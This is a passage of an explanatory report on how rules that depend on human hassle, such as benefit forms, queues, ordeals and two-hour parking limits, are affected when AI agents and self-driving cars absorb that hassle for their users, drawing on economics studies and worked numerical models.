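# Rules that rely on human inconvenience and AI agents that remove it

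## What it means for a rule to rely on inconvenience

A shop sells a television for $800 and promises $200 back to any buyer who fills in and sends a form. Many buyers never get round to it, and the shop was counting on that when it made the offer.

The example comes from Scott Alexander's *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), a short essay about how much small obstacles change what people do. Many institutions rely on such obstacles, often without anyone having planned it. Benefit offices ask for long forms, clinics keep callers on hold, and a two-hour parking limit depends on drivers not bothering to go back and move the car. The rules allow people to do these tiresome things, but most don't, and the institution sets its budget, staffing or prices on that basis. Once software can do them for a few cents, the rule may no longer limit anything, even though its wording hasn't changed.

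In this report, friction means the time, effort, attention or annoyance that a person must spend to do something the rules allow. A fee is not friction, because the payer's loss is somebody else's income. Friction is intended if a rule-maker introduced it, or knowingly kept it, because of its effect on behaviour. It is incidental if nobody chose it, though an institution may have come to depend on it.

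It can be hard to tell whether a rule relies on inconvenience or is merely inconvenient. In *Bureaucracy As Active Ingredient* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Alexander imagines an insurer that must pay for a $10,000 drug when a patient would die without it. If the insurer sends the doctor a form asking whether the patient really needs the drug, the doctor ticks yes every time. If the doctor first has to spend an hour on painful phone calls, the doctor will still make them for a dying patient, but may talk a mildly ill one into trying something cheaper. The scheme then relies on the inconvenience of the calls to screen out patients who don't need the drug. Alexander goes on to doubt this explanation, because American driving-licence offices are also notorious for bureaucracy, yet gain nothing by putting off people who only slightly want a licence. An insurer's bureaucracy may likewise serve no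 purpose.

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) argue in *Administrative Burden* that the hassle of dealing with government is often a deliberate political choice, which appeals to politicians because few people notice the length of a form. Their evidence is a history of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, under three governors of Wisconsin. Two governors shortened forms and opened new ways to apply; the third added a processing fee for renewals and a longer wait for people who had missed premiums. The researchers infer intention from the match between these changes and each governor's politics. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one state, and a politician who wants a harder form can always say that it prevents fraud. In other fields, friction is openly deliberate. *The Dataset Friction Framework* (2026), a proposal for measuring how hard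 public data are to use, separates "engineered" from accidental friction, citing a data service that releases its free version late so that customers keep paying for the live one.

Delegation means having someone or something else deal with the friction in one's place. It is much older than AI, and tax preparers and claims companies make a living from it. It also works. In research that Moynihan and colleagues cite, Schanzenbach found that helping people apply for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, raised applications by almost 80% compared with only telling them they were eligible. But human help takes up somebody's working time, which has kept it scarce.

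An AI agent uses a language model and tools such as a browser or email to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In November 2026 Google began adding a free "Task" mode to its Gemini assistant for hundreds of millions of people in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes a Google executive asking Gemini for an early Friday car service. Gemini phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked the service in under five minutes. Grok Bot, a rival product for paying subscribers, also negotiates bills by phone, though PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) notes that the subscriber is legally responsible for the calls.

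### A test for reliance

Would the rule-maker have written the same rule if using it cost nothing? If not, the rule relies on inconvenience.

The rebate fails this test, because if every buyer claimed it, the shop would be selling the television for $600. The driving licence passes, because the office is willing to license every competent driver and doesn't need the wait. BadgerCare, Wisconsin's 1999 extension of public insurance to more working families, also passes, though less obviously. The state reserved the power to close enrolment if more people enrolled than the budget could cover. Because this written cap protected the budget, the state did not need a difficult form to limit enrolment, and it simplified the form.

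A rule can rely on inconvenience even if nobody intended it to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. Those budgets would have to be larger if everyone entitled claimed, whether or not any official wanted the forms to put people off. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, claims more generally that many public services "rely on friction to stay viable". *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the civic-technology charity mySociety, describes planning objections, letters to elected representatives, freedom-of-information requests and responses to consultations as "rationed through friction", meaning that fewer people take part than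 otherwise might because the process seems slow or seems to need expertise.

Rule-makers rarely record what they would have done if there were no hassle, so budgets and staffing levels are usually better evidence of that than anyone's recollection. Forms also collect information as well as deterring people. If an agent accurately fills in a form that asks for an applicant's income, the office still gets that information and loses only the deterrent. A rule that needed only the information therefore works as well as before.

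### A simple model of use

Let b be the amount a person expects to gain from using a rule, and c the inconvenience of using it, both measured in dollars. The person uses the rule when b is greater than c. The rule's text determines who may use it, but the number of people who do also depends on c. If c falls, use can rise severalfold without any change to the text.

Take an invented case. The law entitles 1,000 people to make a claim. The claim is worth a different amount to each of them, and these values run evenly from $0 to $200. The office can handle 250 claims. With friction c, the share of people whose claim is worth more than the trouble is 1 − c/200, so

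number of claims = 1,000 × (1 − c/200) = 1,000 − 5c.

When the hassle of filing is equivalent to losing $150, 250 people file claims, which is exactly as many as the office can handle. If an agent reduces the hassle to the equivalent of $10, 950 people file, nearly four times as many, because each dollar of reduction adds five claimants.

The office can be overloaded even if few people have agents. If one person in ten has one, regardless of what their claim is worth, the 900 people without agents make 225 claims and the 100 with agents make 95. The total of 320 is 28% more than the office can process.

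The overload does not go away on its own either. Suppose everyone knows that the office draws 250 claims by lot and rejects the rest. Some people stop claiming because they might lose the draw. With n claims in the draw, the chance of winning is 250/n, so a person claims only if b × 250/n is more than the $10 cost of claiming, which means b above n/25. Putting n/25 in place of c in the formula gives n = 1,000 − n/5, or about 833 claims. Most people still claim because a 30% chance of winning is worth more than $10 to them.

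Real people depart from this calculation in several ways, which Moynihan and colleagues list: they misjudge risks, prefer the status quo, give too much weight to today's trouble against next year's benefit, and freeze when they have too many choices. A burden that looks minor to the official who designed it may therefore stop many people. Alexander's essay collects such cases. Almost anyone in China can get round the state's internet filter with a free proxy and some instructions, but having to look for the proxy is enough to discourage casual curiosity. The blog Overcoming Bias would publish contributions from readers who emailed a moderator, but very few did. When some of the same people could post directly on a sister site, Less Wrong, dozens started writing. Alexander admits that embarrassment may explain part of the difference. Most of his evidence is anecdotal, though he also cites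 a study by Prelec and Simester in which people at an auction bid twice as much for the same prize when they used credit as when they used cash.

The model still holds, provided that c stands for the friction people feel rather than the time a task takes. Schmitz and colleagues accept that individuals rarely act in a financially optimal way, but argue that the same reasoning often describes a whole population well. They point to Boston, where an app for requesting city services raised the number of reports by 33%. They also note that agents can raise b as well as lower c, because a better application may win more.

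### Three burdens, and what an agent can do about them

Researchers have already divided c into components for dealings with government. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) defines administrative burdens as the frictions people face in encounters with public services. The standard division into learning, compliance and psychological costs comes from Moynihan and colleagues, and Schmitz and colleagues match each kind to things that AI agents can do.

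| Burden | What it asks of a person | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply | Look for entitlements, compare personal data with the eligibility rules, put regulations into plain language |
| Compliance costs | Completing forms, producing documents, renewing on time | Write the text, work through the website, find and attach documents, watch the deadlines |
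| Psychological costs | Bearing stigma, stress and a loss of autonomy | Remember the whole case, check on progress, deal with rejections and follow-up calls |

Having to find out about a benefit keeps out people who would gain a good deal from it. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues review, 43% of those eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, had never heard of it. Reminders from the tax authority raised the share of eligible people who claimed by 41% among those who had not claimed at first. An AI agent that checks for entitlements every month serves as a continual reminder.

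The evidence is strongest for compliance costs. Among people who were not receiving food aid, 40% cited the paperwork and another 37% cited the difficulty of finding time to apply around work or family. Language models reduce these costs most directly because so much of the work is writing. Schmitz and colleagues collected cases of agentic flooding, in which agents cause a surge of requests that strains a public service. In nearly all of these cases, the model had only produced text. People did the remaining steps by hand, so a good part of the compliance cost has yet to fall.

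The evidence on psychological costs is less clear. Attempts to reduce the shame of claiming benefits, such as letters telling people that many of their peers claim, have not clearly raised take-up. An agent that handles the phone call does not make someone comfortable about living on food aid. In fact, 27% of likely eligible people outside the programme said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on handouts. Digital agents also cannot attend an interview in person. The $10 in the worked example is therefore far too low for a stigmatised benefit with a compulsory interview.

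Moynihan and colleagues do not treat burdens as bad in themselves, because many serve legitimate purposes. For the same reason, they avoid the term "red tape", which scholars reserve for rules that have no legitimate purpose.

### When friction is load-bearing

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* (2025) starts from Alexander's essay and extends the point from public offices to almost everything people do. It ranks activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers whatever happens automatically or by default, level 1 what is legal and easy, and level 2 what anyone can get, but only with some annoyance. At level 3 an activity is illegal, or tricky enough to risk legal trouble or a serious loss of status. At level 4 the authorities will try to stop it, at level 5 they will go to extreme lengths to stop it, and at level 6 it is physically impossible. The scale deliberately combines legal barriers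 with nuisances because Mowshowitz thinks what matters in practice is what happens when somebody tries. The main example is sports betting in the United States, where participation rose sharply after betting moved from level 2 to level 1. Mowshowitz considers the change a mistake and would return betting to level 2 rather than ban it.

On this scale, current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1, and sometimes effectively to level 0. Mowshowitz thinks this is good by default, because friction such as paperwork and phone calls wastes time, fills people with dread and leaves useful things undone. Removing friction causes trouble when the friction is "load bearing", and the essay gives five main reasons why it might be. The activity may be antisocial. It may be harmless until somebody exploits it at scale, as with a generous returns policy or an open inbox. It may work as a signal, like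 a handwritten thank-you note. It may use up something scarce or burden other people, so that friction limits it as a price would. Or it may compete with alternatives that are still a nuisance, so that making it easy steers people towards it.

The effort of writing emails used to limit how many an open inbox received, but AI agents are already removing that limit. Muir (2026), in *AI is going to become very, very annoying*, reports 20 to 30 emails a day from agents on a single new service, each offering some small job for a few dollars. Muir observes that the friction has moved from the writer to the reader.

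Mowshowitz expects that when a friction that a rule relies on disappears, the remedy will often be to add a different one deliberately, and prefers one that destroys as little value as possible. In the worked example, the 250 claimants each go through hassle equivalent to $150, or $37,500 in total, to obtain claims worth $43,750 to them, and nobody receives the $37,500. Replacing the hassle with a $150 fee would produce the same 250 claims in the model, and the office would keep the money. Outside the model, the fee would also shut out people who have time but no cash, and Mowshowitz grants that charging is sometimes impractical or socially unacceptable.

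The economist Eric Crampton takes much the same position in *A small tweak that could avert driverless car gridlock* (2026): removing friction is usually right, but some of it is holding other things up. How much of it is, nobody has counted. Alexander's licence office is a warning against finding a hidden purpose behind every queue, and the presumption against friction puts the work of proof where it belongs, on whoever wants to keep a particular hassle. That person has to name the job it does. The main candidates are these:

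- Price: people pay in time or effort instead of money, and those who want the thing least stay away.
- Queue: willingness to wait or keep trying settles who gets a scarce place first.
- Limit on claims: the trouble of applying holds the total to what an office can process or afford.
- Evidence of merit or sincerity: taking the trouble suggests a real need, a real interest or a real ability.
- Pause for thought: a delay gives people time to change their minds.
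- Source of profit: customers who give up leave their money with the seller.

One friction may serve several of these purposes at once. The hour of phone calls the insurer requires takes up the doctor's time, picks out the patients in serious need, and saves the insurer $10,000 whenever a doctor gives up.

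## Waiting and effort as a price

Unlike a fee, a queue raises no money. The hours people spend in it are a deadweight loss, since they lose the time and no one gains from it. The economic case for using a queue anyway is that some people give up far more than others by waiting an hour, and those who give up less may be the ones the institution is trying to reach.

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gave this argument its standard form and introduced the term "ordeal" for a burden on applicants that benefits nobody else. It addresses the problem that a government cannot see need directly, only signs of it, such as low earnings, which people can fake or arrange. If a condition hurts people who do this ("impostors") more than it hurts the intended recipients, the government can attach it to the benefit and afford to pay the intended recipients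 more.

Their worked example has two workers, one of whom earns twice the other's hourly wage. The government wants to tax the better-paid worker and give the money to the other, but if the transfer is too generous, the better-paid worker will work less and claim it too. Without a tight limit on recipients' earnings, the transfer cannot safely exceed 1.25 units. If recipients may earn at most 3.6 units, when the low-wage worker would like to earn about 4.2, claiming becomes so unattractive to the better-paid worker that the transfer can rise to 1.575. The low-wage worker ends up better off despite the restriction.

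An earnings limit hardly hurts the intended recipient at first, because earning slightly less than one would like is a small loss, whereas the first minute of a queue is as much of a waste as the last. Nichols and Zeckhauser are therefore more cautious about ordeals, which they think may help if people differ enough in what they stand to gain. In their example, one applicant would get 100 units of satisfaction from a benefit and another would get 10, so an ordeal that takes 11 units from each keeps out only the second. They suggest that the tedious procedures in many benefit programmes may work this way, but their paper is purely theoretical and offers no evidence that they do.

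### Two people and a $100 benefit

Suppose an office gives $100 to anyone who waits four hours. One person earns $10 an hour and another $40, and both would otherwise be at work. The wait costs the first person $40 in lost wages and the second $160. The first applies and gains $60, while the second stays at work, so the office reaches the poorer person without asking anyone about income.

A fee could not have done this, because each of them gains $100 from the benefit. Both would pay any fee below $100, and neither would pay more than $100.

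Any wait between two and a half and ten hours separates the two people. If the wait lasts h hours, the poorer person applies as long as 10h is less than 100, and the better-paid one stays away once 40h is more than 100. The shortest wait in that range wastes the least. At four hours, the poorer person loses $15 more than is needed to separate them.

If both people now have an agent that does the waiting for $5, both apply, each keeps $95, and the office pays out $200 instead of $100. If the office has only $100 and splits it, each receives $50 and keeps $45. The poorer person then keeps $15 less than with the queue, but the two together keep $90 instead of $60. In that case, the queue was better only if a dollar is worth more than three times as much to the poorer person as to the other.

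In the reverse case, the office has no queue but requires long forms. The poorer person reads with difficulty and would find the forms as bad as losing $120. The better-paid person does paperwork all day and would find them as bad as losing $60. Only the better-paid person applies, so the ordeal has excluded the wrong person. Changing the length of the forms won't fix this if they are always twice as hard for the poorer person, because any form long enough to deter the better-paid person would also deter the poorer one.

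Here the $5 agent improves the outcome. The poorer person gets $95 instead of nothing. Even if the office has only $100 to split between the two, both gain. The poorer person gets $45 instead of nothing, and the better-paid one gets $45 instead of $40, because nobody spends $60 worth of effort on forms anymore.

An ordeal improves targeting, meaning how well a benefit reaches its intended recipients, if it burdens people with less need more heavily, and worsens targeting if the reverse is true. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, a study of American disability benefits, derive both cases from one small model. People are either able or unable to work much, and within each group the taste for working is spread evenly over a range of width R. If a new hurdle adds Δc to a group's burden of applying, the share of that group who apply falls by Δc/R, so the application rate falls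 more in the group that the hurdle burdens more. They expect demands on people's time to deter more of those who are able to work, whose time is worth more, and complicated paperwork to deter more of those who are not.

### Why a clinic might prefer a queue

*Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020) applies the idea to health care, where insurers or the state pay most of the bill and patients have little reason to limit their use of care. A clinic's possible patients might be middle-class or poor, and mildly or significantly ill, and the clinic might want to treat those who are both poor and significantly ill. If it sells appointments to whoever will pay, middle-class patients take them, including those who are only mildly ill. If it charges nothing and lets a line form, mildly ill people decide that the wait isn't worth it and significantly ill middle-class people pay for faster care elsewhere,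 which leaves the poor, significantly ill patients in line.

This assumes that sick poor people are able to wait. Zeckhauser admits that some are not, such as a very ill single parent of three young children, or a worker who loses pay for every hour away. But somebody who enjoys reading magazines will happily wait with a trivial complaint. Zeckhauser concludes that waiting picks out the patients with most to gain only if everyone loses roughly the same by waiting an hour. In the two-person example, waiting worked because those losses differed. The office was trying to identify poverty, and losing little by waiting is a fair sign of poverty but a much worse sign of illness.

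Waiting for an appointment can sort patients in another way, because some of them get better during the wait. Zeckhauser cites average waits in Canada of 3.8 weeks for cancer treatment and 39 weeks for orthopaedic surgery, and finds the difference unsurprising because back pain, unlike cancer, often clears up by itself. An agent can wait on hold for a patient, but the patient still has to live with the condition until treatment.

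How heavy should an ordeal be? Zeckhauser's answer depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Take a treatment that costs 10 to provide and for which patients pay 1, so that each patient costs the funder 9. Add an ordeal equivalent to a cost of D, and patients face a total price P of 1 + D. A slightly heavier ordeal costs every remaining patient that extra amount. For each unit added, it also drives away a fraction e/P of the patients, and saves the funder 9 on each. The two effects balance when P = 9e, so the best ordeal is

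D = 9e − 1,

which gives the same values as Zeckhauser's own examples. With an elasticity of 1, the best ordeal is 8, and 111 people seek treatment. With an elasticity of 0.11, the best ordeal is zero. Few people have their gall bladder out because it is cheap, so a queue for the operation would only waste their time. Cosmetic surgery, if anyone subsidised it as heavily, would be another matter.

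Under the same assumptions, demand is 100 × (10/P)^e, where e is the elasticity. If agents eliminate the ordeal when the elasticity is 1, the number of patients rises from 111 to 1,000 and the funder's bill rises from 1,000 to 9,000. When the elasticity is 0.11, nothing changes, because there was no ordeal to eliminate. Agents therefore do the most damage where the rule-maker had the best reason to impose an ordeal.

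Zeckhauser also describes a trial in Kenya by Dupas and colleagues that supports the theory. Some households received chlorine solution for their drinking water at home, while others received vouchers and had to walk to a local market centre to redeem them. The walk considerably reduced the amount of chlorine handed out but hardly reduced the amount people put in their water, because much of the chlorine delivered to homes had gone unused.

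### A test in 400 Indonesian villages

A larger experiment tested whether poor people are more likely to put up with an ordeal. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, worked with the Indonesian government on a cash benefit worth about $130 a year for six years, meant for roughly the poorest 5% of households. Officials can't easily observe how much a household consumes, so they ask about 30 visible things, such as the type of roof or whether there is a motorcycle, and estimate consumption from the answers.

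The researchers randomly split 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, surveyors listed likely poor households with help from local leaders, visited them, and automatically enrolled those who passed the asset test. In the other, anyone who wanted the benefit had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the same test there. Surveyors then rechecked most of the successful applicants at home.

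Applying cost the average household only about $1.70 in time and fares, yet this cost strongly affected who applied. The share of households applying fell from 61% at the 5th percentile of consumption to 39% in the middle of the distribution and 10% at the 95th percentile. Beneficiaries in the villages with applications consumed 21% less per person than beneficiaries in the other villages. The gap was only 11%, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers compared villages within the same area, but it was 18 to 19% in a larger follow-up sample.

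Applications also helped more of the very poor get the benefit, which is surprising for an ordeal. Of the poorest 5%, 16% received it where they had to apply and 7% where enrolment was automatic, probably in part because surveyors had never visited some of the poorest homes. Of the richer half, 1% received it with applications and 2.5% without. Even with applications, 84% of the poorest 5% missed out. Households in the 200 villages spent about $70,000 worth of time and fares on applying, and 87% of that was spent by people who got nothing.

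Alatas and colleagues then made applying harder. They put some registration sites an average of 0.27 kilometres from people's homes and others 1.88 kilometres away. The nearer sites attracted 15% more applicants, but the researchers found no difference in how rich or poor the extra applicants were. In half the villages, husband and wife had to apply together. That made no clear difference either, perhaps because a letter from the head of the hamlet could excuse an absent spouse, and more than a quarter of applicants brought one.

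Alatas and colleagues fitted a model to the data to explain why a little friction sorted people so well and more friction did no better. They estimate that about 20% of the sorting came from differences in how burdensome applying was for rich and poor people, and the other 80% came from richer people's expectation that they would fail the asset test.

Suppose the office in the two-person example checks incomes and catches the better-paid applicant nineteen times out of twenty. A claim is now worth only $5 to that person, so a half-hour wait, which costs them $20, is more than enough to deter them. The same wait costs the poorer person $5. A longer wait would cost the poorer person more and achieve nothing. But if an agent will apply for $1, the better-paid person's claim becomes worth making, even though it will probably be rejected. The office then has to check it, and the check fails one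 time in twenty. Where an office combines a small hassle with an imperfect test, cheap applications therefore leave only the test to screen people out.

In the model, waiting alone improved the sorting noticeably only when the average wait exceeded 17 hours. Alatas and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce such long waits. When long queues formed during a pilot, though far shorter than this, villagers gave one another numbers on slips of paper and went home until their turn came.

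### Burdens that keep out the wrong people

American disability benefits are much closer to the reverse case. The Social Security Administration's local field offices help people apply. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas whose nearest office closed later. After a closing, applications fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%.

The gap between these figures matters more than either figure alone. If 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded, 90 now apply and 42 succeed. Eight of the ten people who gave up would therefore have succeeded, assuming that those who still apply do as well without the office's help as they did with it. The losses were greatest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

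Crowding at the neighbouring offices seems to have been a bigger obstacle than distance, which added only 0.2 hours of driving for the average applicant. In their calculations, Deshpande and Li assume that crowding added 15 hours to an application that already takes 40. Their estimates for an average closing add up to losses of nearly $13 million a year, against savings of about $2.4 million. These totals depend on accepting the current eligibility standards. Somebody who thinks that moderately disabled people should not receive the benefit would count many of the losses as savings.

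Field office staff help applicants with the forms, so closing an office leaves applicants to do more of the work themselves. Delegating the forms to a competent agent would have the opposite effect. It might bring back many of the people who gave up, and based on these figures, most of them would be people the programme is for.

Conditions on a benefit can fail in a similar way. Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, re-analysed five randomised trials of cash transfers with education requirements. Between 4.6% and 37% of eligible households did not meet the requirements, and these households were often poorer than those that did. An AI agent can't help much here because it cannot attend school for a child.

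### When the people who stay away cost little

In insurance, an ordeal can be a mistake even when it works as the theory intends and deters the people who value the benefit least. Shepard and Wagner (2022), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, studied a subsidised health insurance programme in Massachusetts that gave the poorest applicants free cover. Once approved, these applicants were supposed to choose a plan by phone, post or online. Until 2010, the programme chose one for anyone who didn't. After it stopped doing this, people who failed to choose went without insurance.

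New enrolment in this group fell by 33%. There was no comparable drop in a slightly better-off group that had always had to choose. Earlier evidence suggests the programme would have had to raise premiums by $470 a year to reduce enrolment as much.

The people who dropped out were younger, healthier and poorer than the rest, and their medical spending was 44% lower. Shepard and Wagner estimate that insurance was worth 28% less to them. The extra step screened out people who valued the insurance less, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict, but these were also the people who cost least to insure. The sickest tenth of enrollees cost the programme about $1,400 a month each, and the healthiest tenth about $90. Economists call it adverse selection when the people who most want insurance are also the most expensive to cover.

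A hypothetical example with two applicants shows why this weakens the case for ordeals. Insurance is worth $1,000 a month to a sick person and costs $1,100 to provide, while for a healthy person it is worth $300 and costs $200. A hassle equivalent to $400 deters the healthy person, whose insurance is worth $100 more than it costs, but not the sick person, whose insurance costs $100 more than it is worth. The ordeal therefore selects the applicant who values insurance more, but not the one whose insurance has the greater net value. This happens, roughly, whenever cost falls faster than value between the keenest applicants and the least keen.

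In Shepard and Wagner's main estimate, the Massachusetts step sorted people backwards, excluding a group that offered more value per dollar than the group that enrolled. In some other versions, the two groups offered about the same value per dollar. Few people would want to turn the sick applicant away, and the researchers allow for that. If a dollar of benefit to these low-income enrollees counts for more than about $1.30, the best policy is to cover everyone, which leaves no one for an ordeal to screen out. The argument is strongest for insurance and has little force for a benefit that pays everyone the same amount.

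Most of those who dropped out seem to have been inattentive or forgetful, since the plans were free and they had already applied. An agent that read their mail could have chosen a plan for them in seconds. But people who overlooked a letter about free health insurance may not have set up an agent either.

### Newer evidence from American programmes

Kleinman (2026) calls the conflict between these two views of application costs unresolved, and the latest American research, some of which favours ordeals, doesn't settle it. At the American Economic Association session *Targeting and Program Take-Up* (2026), Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas presented evidence on eight transfer programmes. Recipients consumed less and had lower lifetime incomes than similar eligible people who did not receive the benefit. The researchers value this sorting at about nine cents per dollar transferred, which in some programmes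 is enough to offset the social costs of making people claim.

At the same session, Unrath presented a study of everyone who received SNAP food aid in California between 2005 and 2023. Recipients must periodically report their circumstances, and this requirement causes better-off recipients to leave the program at higher rates. But most of those who leave are still eligible, and the reports are so expensive to administer that Unrath recommends asking for them less often.

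People also tend not to claim small amounts. Wu found that when SNAP raised its income limits, many households became eligible for low benefits but few of them enrolled. Claims like these are the most likely to appear once an agent removes most of the effort of applying.

*Takeup and Targeting*, by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, reports an experiment on making it easier to apply for SNAP, with 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified but were not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help. The people who responded to either approach were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted: they had higher incomes, were less sick and received smaller benefits. The hassle had therefore been keeping out less needy people, but Finkelstein and Notowidigdo don't take this as support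 for ordeals. They find signs that needier people have more trouble acting in their own interest, in which case the help went first to people who needed it less.

In 2012 Virginia introduced a single statewide online application for food aid, public health insurance and cash assistance. Previously, applicants had to mail long paperwork or take it to a local office. *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* (Cholli and Wu, 2026) compares places near an office with places further away to isolate the effect of travel, and looks for a jump at the launch date in places near an office to capture the website's other effects. The website increased the number of people receiving more than one benefit by 57,000, or 4.1%.

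Between 38% and 62% of the increase came from people who already had one benefit and added another. They had weaker ties to work and more contact with the criminal justice system than either the newcomers or those who would have claimed several benefits anyway. The old paperwork had therefore been keeping extra help from some of the most disadvantaged people in the system.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rafkin and colleagues measure the effect of having to apply at all by comparing people who claim with people who don't. Studies of office closings and websites measure the effect of making an existing burden somewhat heavier or lighter. The Indonesian experiment measured both effects, and found that having to apply improved targeting while a longer journey did not. Studies of moderate changes may therefore be a poor guide to agents, which can remove almost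 the whole burden, including the small initial part that seems to produce most of the improvement in targeting.

### What agents do to the sorting

For everyone who has one, an agent reduces the burden to the same few dollars. Good sorting and bad sorting then disappear together, and which of them an institution loses depends on what the old burden was doing. If only some people have agents, the result can be worse than either. In the two-person example, with no check on incomes, the applicants are:

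| Burden | Nobody has an agent | Both have one | Only the better-paid person has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour wait ($40 to the poorer person, $160 to the better-paid one) | Poorer person only | Both | Both |
| Long forms ($120 and $60) | Better-paid person only | Both | Better-paid person only |

When only the better-paid person has an agent, the wait no longer has the useful effect of keeping that person out, but the forms still do harm by excluding the poorer one.

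The office may then make things worse by trying to restore the old limit. If it notices the extra claims and lengthens the wait to eleven hours, the wait costs the poorer person $110, so they give up. The better-paid person's agent still charges $5. The queue now selects people who have agents, and making it longer strengthens that selection.

Alatas and colleagues describe an older version of the same problem. Beyond a certain distance, richer applicants take a bus while poorer ones still walk, so each further kilometre can burden the poor more than the rich. Bus fares did not explain their results in Indonesia, where most people, rich or poor, would use motor transport for a long trip. But the mechanism is general. Once richer people have an easier way to bear a burden, increasing it mainly hurts the people who lack that option.

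Price may not decide who has an agent, since Google already offers one for free. The evidence on free help is mixed. In the SNAP experiment, free help reached less needy people first. In Virginia, it reached some very disadvantaged people, but many of them already received another benefit and so had some practice dealing with the office. If agents spread in the same way, people who already claim one benefit will get the others they are entitled to, and people who have never applied for anything will benefit last.

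## Parking limits and cars that move themselves

In many American cities a visitor may park free for two hours on a residential street, while residents with permits may stay as long as they like. A visitor who wants to stay longer has to come back and move the car. The limit hardly affects a shopper who needs ninety minutes, but a commuter with an eight-hour day has to leave work three times, drive to another space and walk back. If each move takes twenty minutes, the moves take up an hour a day, and most commuters will pay for a garage or take the train instead.

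Cities have long wanted to keep all-day parkers off certain streets. Oklahoma City installed the first parking meter in 1935 because employees were filling the spaces in front of shops, as Millard-Ball recounts in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019). Meters discourage all-day parking by charging for it, while time limits on free parking discourage it by making drivers return to move their cars. A driverless car can move itself, so its driver doesn't have to return.

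A self-driving car can leave a two-hour parking space just before its time is up, find another, and repeat this until its owner finishes work. Millard-Ball puts the running cost of an electric car at about 13 cents a kilometre, so three moves of a kilometre each would cost about 40 cents. The owner complies with the limit but still parks free all day, which the limit was meant to prevent.

### A forecast from 2019

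Millard-Ball studied what the owners of driverless cars would do in downtown San Francisco, where parking is expensive. Millard-Ball assumed that most of these cars would be privately owned and serve one person, who gets out at work and needs the car again later. The study appeared four years before the city had a full-time commercial robotaxi service.

The car can avoid paying for parking in three ways. It can park in a free street space further out, moving every two hours where there is a limit. It can also go home, or cruise, which means driving around until its owner calls. Millard-Ball used 86,453 car trips to downtown from the county's model of a typical weekday in 2015. About 61% involved paid parking, at an average of $2.94 an hour. For each trip, Millard-Ball calculated the cost of every option and assumed the car would take the cheapest.

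San Francisco had about 249,000 unmetered street spaces, including 80,000 in permit areas, where city surveys found 86% occupied on weekday mornings. If the other streets were equally full, about 35,000 spaces were empty, while about 18,200 cars were paying to park downtown at the busiest hour. A car that dropped its owner at the Ferry Building, on the waterfront, would typically find a permit-area block 5.6 kilometres away, and the round trip would cost $1.46. Sending the car home would usually cost more. The average trip downtown was 18.3 kilometres, so the round trip would cost nearly $5.

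The cost of cruising depends on speed. For an electric car, Millard-Ball estimates that

cost per hour = $0.233 + $0.123 × speed in kilometres per hour.

Cruising costs about $2 an hour at 14 kilometres an hour, the average speed on downtown's main streets in the afternoon peak, and $0.48 an hour at 2 kilometres an hour. Unlike a car carrying a passenger, an empty car that is only passing the time doesn't have to cover any distance, so its cheapest option is to barely move. Congestion therefore makes cruising cheaper, even when the cruising cars cause it.

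Millard-Ball ran a traffic simulation to see how slow cruising cars could get, adding 7,500 of them at two-second intervals. At each junction, a car turned into the street with the slowest traffic, avoiding only streets close to gridlock. The cars did not communicate, yet they kept ending up on the same few streets. By the time there were 4,000 cars, equal to less than 15% of peak parking demand, their speed had fallen below 2 kilometres an hour. When the cars turned at random, they went about 5 kilometres an hour faster. The simulation contained no other traffic, so on real streets the cars would have started out slower.

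With cruising at $0.48 an hour, the cheapest options were:

| What the car does | Share of trips | Average cost per hour | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks as before, almost always free | 39% | $0.00 | None |
| Parks free on the street | 13% | $0.22 | 10.3 km |
| Goes home | 8% | $0.20 | 5.0 km |
| Cruises | 40% | $0.48 | 2.7 km |

The average cost of parking falls from $4.66 a trip to $0.48, and cheaper parking attracts more drivers. Millard-Ball uses a typical estimate from earlier research, in which a 1% rise in parking prices reduces car trips by about 0.3%. The number of trips then grows by a factor of

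(4.66 ÷ 0.48)^0.3 ≈ 1.98,

or 98%. The detours make each trip about 8% longer. Millard-Ball adds the two effects to get a 106% increase in driving, although compounding them would give about 113%. Other assumptions about cruising costs and drivers' response to prices produce increases of between 62% and 152%.

Free street parking matters at least as much to the forecast as cruising does. When Millard-Ball assumed that cars could not slow one another down, cruising cost about $2 an hour and only 6% of cars cruised. Most of the others switched to free street spaces, and the average cost was still only $0.69 a trip. A city that prevented traffic jams would therefore still lose most of the deterrent effect of its parking charges, because the two-hour limit would no longer keep commuters out of the free spaces.

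Millard-Ball presents these numbers as an illustration of scale rather than a prediction. They don't account for how garages, employers and governments would respond. They also depend on applying an estimate based on ordinary price changes to a far larger change, a 90% fall.

### What idle robotaxis do

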